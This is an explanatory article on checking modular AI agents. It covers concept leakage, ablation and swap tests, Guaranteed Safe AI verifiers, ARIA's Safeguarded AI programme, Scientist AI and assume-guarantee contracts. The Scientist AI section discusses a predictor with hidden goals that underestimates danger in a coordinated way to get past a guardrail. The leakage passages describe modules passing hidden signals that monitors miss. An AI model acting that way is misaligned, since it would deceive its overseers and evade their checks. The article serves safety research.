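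Leakage grew when training put little weight on concept accuracy, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the outputs could carry more information than the concepts required. The researchers also traced leakage to a final predictor of the wrong form. If the correct rule is too complicated for that predictor, training can move part of the rule into the concepts.

Benchmarks have begun to adopt the concepts-task score. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses it together with purity, a measure of whether each true concept matches one output instead of being spread over several. But a low concepts-task score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and a fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017. ECBM scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing leaked through them.

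Estimating mutual information is also difficult when an output is a long vector. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on artificial data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which compares a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the reported concepts and counts any advantage of the second as leakage.

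*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that doesn't require estimating information. The test retrains a model with concept labels from other, randomly chosen images, so the labels no longer describe the input image. If the model can still predict the answer well, information must be getting through in some way other than the concepts' intended meanings. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly in this test and a second one.

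#### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because people can rarely list every concept a task requires. For example, if a model has to identify reptiles and its list of concepts omits "scales", a strict bottleneck will make it less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage if correcting the concepts still improves the answer, and he proposes training models to perform well when a person supplies all the concepts.

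Waymo made a similar tradeoff when it let learned vectors pass between its modules alongside readable lists of objects. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's answers, even without leakage. This is a fair reply to people who expect a complete explanation, but it helps less if the missing concept is a hazard. An engineer who notices that a robot needs the concept "wet floor" can add it to the list, but leakage lets the robot perform well without it, so no one notices that it is missing.

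### Four tests of a module's function

An engineer can test whether a module does its job by removing it, swapping it for one known to be good, changing its output or limiting how much it can pass on. Each test can catch an unfaithful module, but an unfaithful module can also pass it:

| Test | Example in the warehouse | Passing result | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the world model | The robot does worse | That it was using the forecasts and not something else in the module's output |
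| Swap | Replace perception with a laser that measures the box's position | The robot does at least as well | That the planner uses the position at all |
| Intervention | Change the reported position from 5 cm to 40 cm, the loading mark | The robot stops planning another push | That nothing else in the state also affects the plan |
| Limited capacity | Let through only "obstacle" or "no obstacle" | The robot still does well | That the one bit means "obstacle" |

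Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, because removing a faithful world model may do little harm if the policy contains its own copy of the forecasts. Béna and Goodman note that studies of brain damage have the same weakness, and that removing one part at a time may not be enough to establish causation. It helps to remove several parts together or to keep only the module being tested, as in the experiment that left TD-MPC2 only its world model to plan with.

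Swapping in a better module is most revealing when it makes the agent perform worse. The robot described earlier has a world model that falsely predicts that firm pushes overshoot, and this error happens to stop the robot from tipping boxes over. If an engineer replaced it with an accurate world model, the robot would start using firm pushes again and more boxes would fall. This would show that the old world model had been performing part of the critic's function. If a swap doesn't change performance, the planner may not be using the module's output, so swaps need to be paired with ablations.

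Intervening on a number is the most direct test of how the rest of the agent uses it. The test is less informative if the agent was trained with interventions. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, are trained this way, and Parisini and colleagues found that models with more leakage sometimes responded better to corrections. An intervention can also make the latent state inconsistent. If the engineer changes the box's position to 40 cm but the rest of the latent state still encodes a box at 5 cm, the inconsistency alone may make the robot behave strangely.

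Limiting capacity prevents leakage instead of just detecting it. Rounding both 0.90 and 0.91 to "obstacle" removes the difference that carried the message about the floor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such rounding as an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding does not stop all leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about an image than one might expect. The single bit may also come to mean "brake", which matches "obstacle" in most but not all scenes.

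Unlike image classifiers, agents report at every step, so their modules can also pass unintended information through a sequence of reports. Ten consecutive yes-or-no reports can carry ten bits, or 1,024 different messages, to a planner with memory. An engineer who limits an interface to one bit per step therefore also has to check for patterns over time, such as an obstacle report that flickers only when the floor is wet.

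## Guarantees for single modules and for the whole agent

Tests can expose an unfaithful module, but a module that passes them may still fail on an untested input. Some researchers therefore want mathematical guarantees. A guarantee can cover every possible input, but only if its assumptions hold, and many of those assumptions don't hold for an agent that works from camera images.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

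*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting three components between an AI system and the world. A world model describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the warehouse, the specification might require that each push has less than a one-in-a-million chance of sending a box into the walkway, and the robot would carry out only pushes the verifier had approved.

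The AI system behind this gate can be a monolithic network that nobody understands, because only the three components around it have to be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an interpretable world model may be much easier to build than an interpretable policy that performs well, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays it well, but they say only experiments can settle which is easier in a given domain.

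"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. Most learned world models in current agents are trained black-box simulators, which are at level 1 of 5. Verifiers go up to level 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered.

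An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans would also need an accurate model, so such a model must be possible if the AI is. The third is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

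The third reply seems right to me only as a defence of writing assumptions down, since a clearly stated assumption can still be false.

The first shifts the difficulty to determining $\epsilon$, whose worst-case value nobody can measure for a robot with a camera. The second shows that an accurate model can exist, but not that people could read or verify it.

The specification is also hard to write. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a planner optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that many useful specifications are simple, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Because people are unpredictable, they suggest that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one. A car verified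 this way would have had to allow for a pedestrian crossing mid-block in Tempe, but it might also stop whenever someone stood near a kerb.

The proposed design also includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. If the two disagree, the proof may no longer apply, so the monitor gives a warning and a backup controller takes over.

#### The British programme

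The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the programme's machine-learning track because ordinary frontier models would probably soon acquire the abilities the track was meant to develop.

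ARIA moved the £18 million for that track to tools for writing and checking proofs, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity, where formal proofs already have a good record. In an earlier US programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

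ARIA's stated reasons for starting with software are urgency and faster feedback. Software is also much easier to model than a warehouse floor, because programming languages have exact rules. Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems. She notes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

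### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving out the actor. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts, neither with goals of its own: a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

The inference machine averages over theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the warehouse records equally well. One implies a 20% chance that a firm push will tip a certain box, and the other implies no chance. The Scientist AI should report 10%, but a system that had settled on the second theory would report zero. Bengio and colleagues want this caution partly because a planner will otherwise find "false treasures" that exist only in an overconfident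 world model, which is the same problem as model exploitation.

The reason for separating the world model from the inference machine is that describing how the world works can take much less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. A good world model could also generate as many training examples for the inference machine as computing power allows.

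The Scientist AI could serve as a critic for an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking the risky ones. But a user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues would rely on laws, security measures and another instance of the Scientist AI that blocks dangerous requests, but two instances could easily share the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that real training only approximates the ideal probabilities, and that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on short theories in narrow domains.

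#### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument that depends on how the system's predictor is trained. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. During use, a guardrail would withhold an answer if the predicted odds of harm from giving it were too far above those from giving no answer.

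Under stated assumptions, they prove that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is still dangerous with this guardrail in place. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that training does not directly favour those few.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor but not ordinary errors. One wrong forecast can send a box into the walkway without any coordination, and the forecasting errors in Tempe were of this kind. The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would believe from the available data, and those beliefs may be wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the system, adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover human misuse or larger agents built on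 the predictor.

The argument also depends on a method for labelling the data, but the paper gives only requirements for that method, not a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### When training recovers the true state

A proof about the position of a box is useful only if something inside the agent represents that position. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which training must recover the true state variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves such a theorem for JEPA models that take actions into account.

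Their theorem assumes that $d$ hidden quantities describe the world. Each changes according to its own rule, which depends on the previous state, the action and some random noise, and the camera turns all of them into an image. Training rewards the model for predicting its next latent state and for keeping information in that state. Under the theorem's conditions, the best possible solution satisfies

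$$z_i = r_i(s_{\pi(i)}),$$

where each latent number $z_i$ depends on exactly one true quantity. The order $\pi$ and the scales $r_i$ remain unknown, so an engineer would still have to work out which number tracks the box and how to convert it into centimetres.

This is much stronger than showing that a probe can read the state. In a simulated robot task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the true state from an existing model, PLDM, with an $R^2$ of 0.989. But when Liu and colleagues matched individual latent numbers to individual true quantities, the average correlation was only 0.485, because the model had mixed the quantities together.

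A warehouse robot would break most of the theorem's conditions:

| What the theorem assumes | How the robot breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each observation determines the complete state | A box is behind a pillar, or the image doesn't show its weight |
| At least $2d+1$ actions change how the quantities behave, in sufficiently different ways | No push changes how a person in the walkway moves |
| Random disturbances to different quantities are independent | A jolt to the floor moves two boxes at once |
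| Training finds the best possible solution | Training stops at a solution that is merely good |

The condition on actions is especially hard to meet. With ten quantities, the agent needs at least 21 suitable actions, and it must be able to influence every quantity. Many hazards, including pedestrians and other vehicles, are beyond the agent's influence.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions fail. As they removed more of the observed values in a simulation, the average correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.531. Using five distinct actions instead of fifty lowered the correlation from 0.959 to 0.857. Changing the shape of the noise often did little harm. Even when the model recovered the state well, it identified the causal links between quantities less reliably, with an F1 score of about 0.70.

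The method, A-JEPA, also recovered individual quantities better than two existing models in four visual environments. After training on three kinds of robot, it predicted the latent states of two kinds it hadn't been trained on 20 steps ahead with an $R^2$ above 0.90. The method may therefore help even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. However, the theorem covers only what the latent state contains, not whether the planner relies on it.

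### Promises between modules

Engineers can also try to prove an agent safe one module at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each module comes with a promise: if its input has a stated property, its output will have another. When each module's promise supplies what the next one assumes, the promises combine into a guarantee for the whole agent. For the warehouse robot, they might be:

1. **Perception:** if the box is in view and the light is adequate, the reported position is within 2 cm of the true one.
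2. **World model:** if the reported position is within 2 cm and the box weighs less than 20 kg, the forecast is within 5 cm of where the box will stop.
3. **Checking critic:** it accepts a push only if the forecast is at most 55 cm.

Together, these guarantees ensure that an accepted push leaves the box at 60 cm or less, short of the walkway. If the box weighs 25 kg, the second guarantee no longer applies, so the combined guarantee doesn't either. The world model's guarantee also has to hold for every push the planner might propose, because the planner's search will find the exceptions.

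The perception module's guarantee is the hardest to prove. It applies when a box is in view, but the module's input is an array of pixels. To check the guarantee formally, an engineer would have to define which arrays of pixels show a box. Nobody can write that definition, which is why people train neural networks to recognise objects.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way around this, based on work by Sanjit Seshia and others. Engineers can often specify safety for the whole system even when nobody can specify correct object detection. An engineer could state that no box may cross 60 cm, then use a formal model of the rest of the robot to calculate how large a perception error the robot can tolerate. Algorithms can infer some of these interface contracts.

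The result is a precise requirement for perception, such as an error of at most 2 cm, but someone still has to show that the real camera system meets it. Tests can estimate how often the system does so under familiar conditions, but they can't prove that it will for every image. The guarantee for the whole robot therefore depends on how well those tests represent the conditions it will face.

Writing down what each module guarantees can still expose faults. For example, a contract requiring a continuous history of each object's positions would have revealed the conflict between Uber's perception and prediction modules before the crash.

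### How errors combine

High accuracy in each module doesn't ensure high accuracy over a whole run. Suppose perception, the world model and the critic are each right in 99% of steps, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

$$0.99^3 \approx 0.97$$

in a single step, and

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

in every step of a 100-step run. For 95% of such runs to be free of errors, each module could be wrong only about once in 5,800 steps.

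These figures can overstate the risk, because many errors are harmless and an agent that replans can correct others. Errors also tend to cluster. If each module's errors came in bursts of ten steps, with the same average accuracy, about 74% of runs would have no errors. An engineer therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

Between a module and its checker, shared errors are a serious problem. If each fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability $0.01 \times 0.01$, or once in 10,000 cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same rule for redundant components, such as object detectors that use different sensors, and make it conditional on independence. If a fraction $\beta$ of each one's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, the probability is roughly

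$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.00108, or about once in 1,000 cases. When a tenth of their failures are shared, the pair fails about ten times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Adding another checker with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent parts would fail together once in a million cases, but if the shared cause makes all three fail, they still fail together about once in 1,000. Removing the shared cause helps more, for instance by giving the checker its own sensor. Confirming independence also takes many tests. To rule out a joint failure rate of 0.00108 with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 2,800 representative test cases with no joint failures.

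### Tracing an error through the agent

Errors can also pass from one module to the next, as they did in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues follow them through six stages. The stages describe functions, so one network may perform several of them:

| Stage | Possible error in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training data contains no heavy boxes |
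| State and memory | The robot loses track of a box behind a pillar |
| Dynamics and imagination | The world model forecasts 40 cm for a box that will move 5 cm |
| Evaluation and planning | The critic has no rule about the walkway |
| Action and control | The arm pushes too late |
| Feedback and update | Faulty camera readings enter the next round of training |

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. If the world model makes bad forecasts about heavy boxes because its training data included none, they attribute the failure to the data, even though it first appears in the forecasts. When the evidence doesn't identify the earliest fault, they leave the cause unresolved. The cause of the 35 cm gap in the warehouse would remain unresolved until someone made further measurements.

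They call an error decision-critical if it changes a choice that matters for safety. Under the original 60 cm rule, forecasting 43 cm instead of 40 cm doesn't affect whether the critic accepts a push. Forecasting 58 cm instead of 62 cm changes the critic's decision, although the error is only 1 cm larger. Average prediction error doesn't separate decision-critical errors from the rest.

#### Which safety claims have direct evidence

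For each result, Wang and colleagues record whether the study tested the world model itself and how far the measured effects reached, from predictions to plans, the agent's behaviour and long-term operation. OccWorld, which forecasts occupied space around a car, has direct evidence for its predictions and for plans evaluated on recorded data. Those results don't show that a car using it would drive safely.

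Direct experiments in the 163 cited works show that gaps in training data, missing state information and forecasting errors can make agents behave worse in the tasks studied. There is much less evidence about rare hazards and real deployments. The studies don't show that a particular dataset covers rare hazards or that uncertainty estimates are accurate for them, and they don't measure how often outdated memories in deployed agents lead to harm. Few studies trace an error from a prediction to its consequences.

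Wang and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions about the state, the dynamics and possible disturbances. A safety filter that can override a robot's actions may keep the robot's behaviour within limits, but that doesn't certify the world model that proposed those actions.
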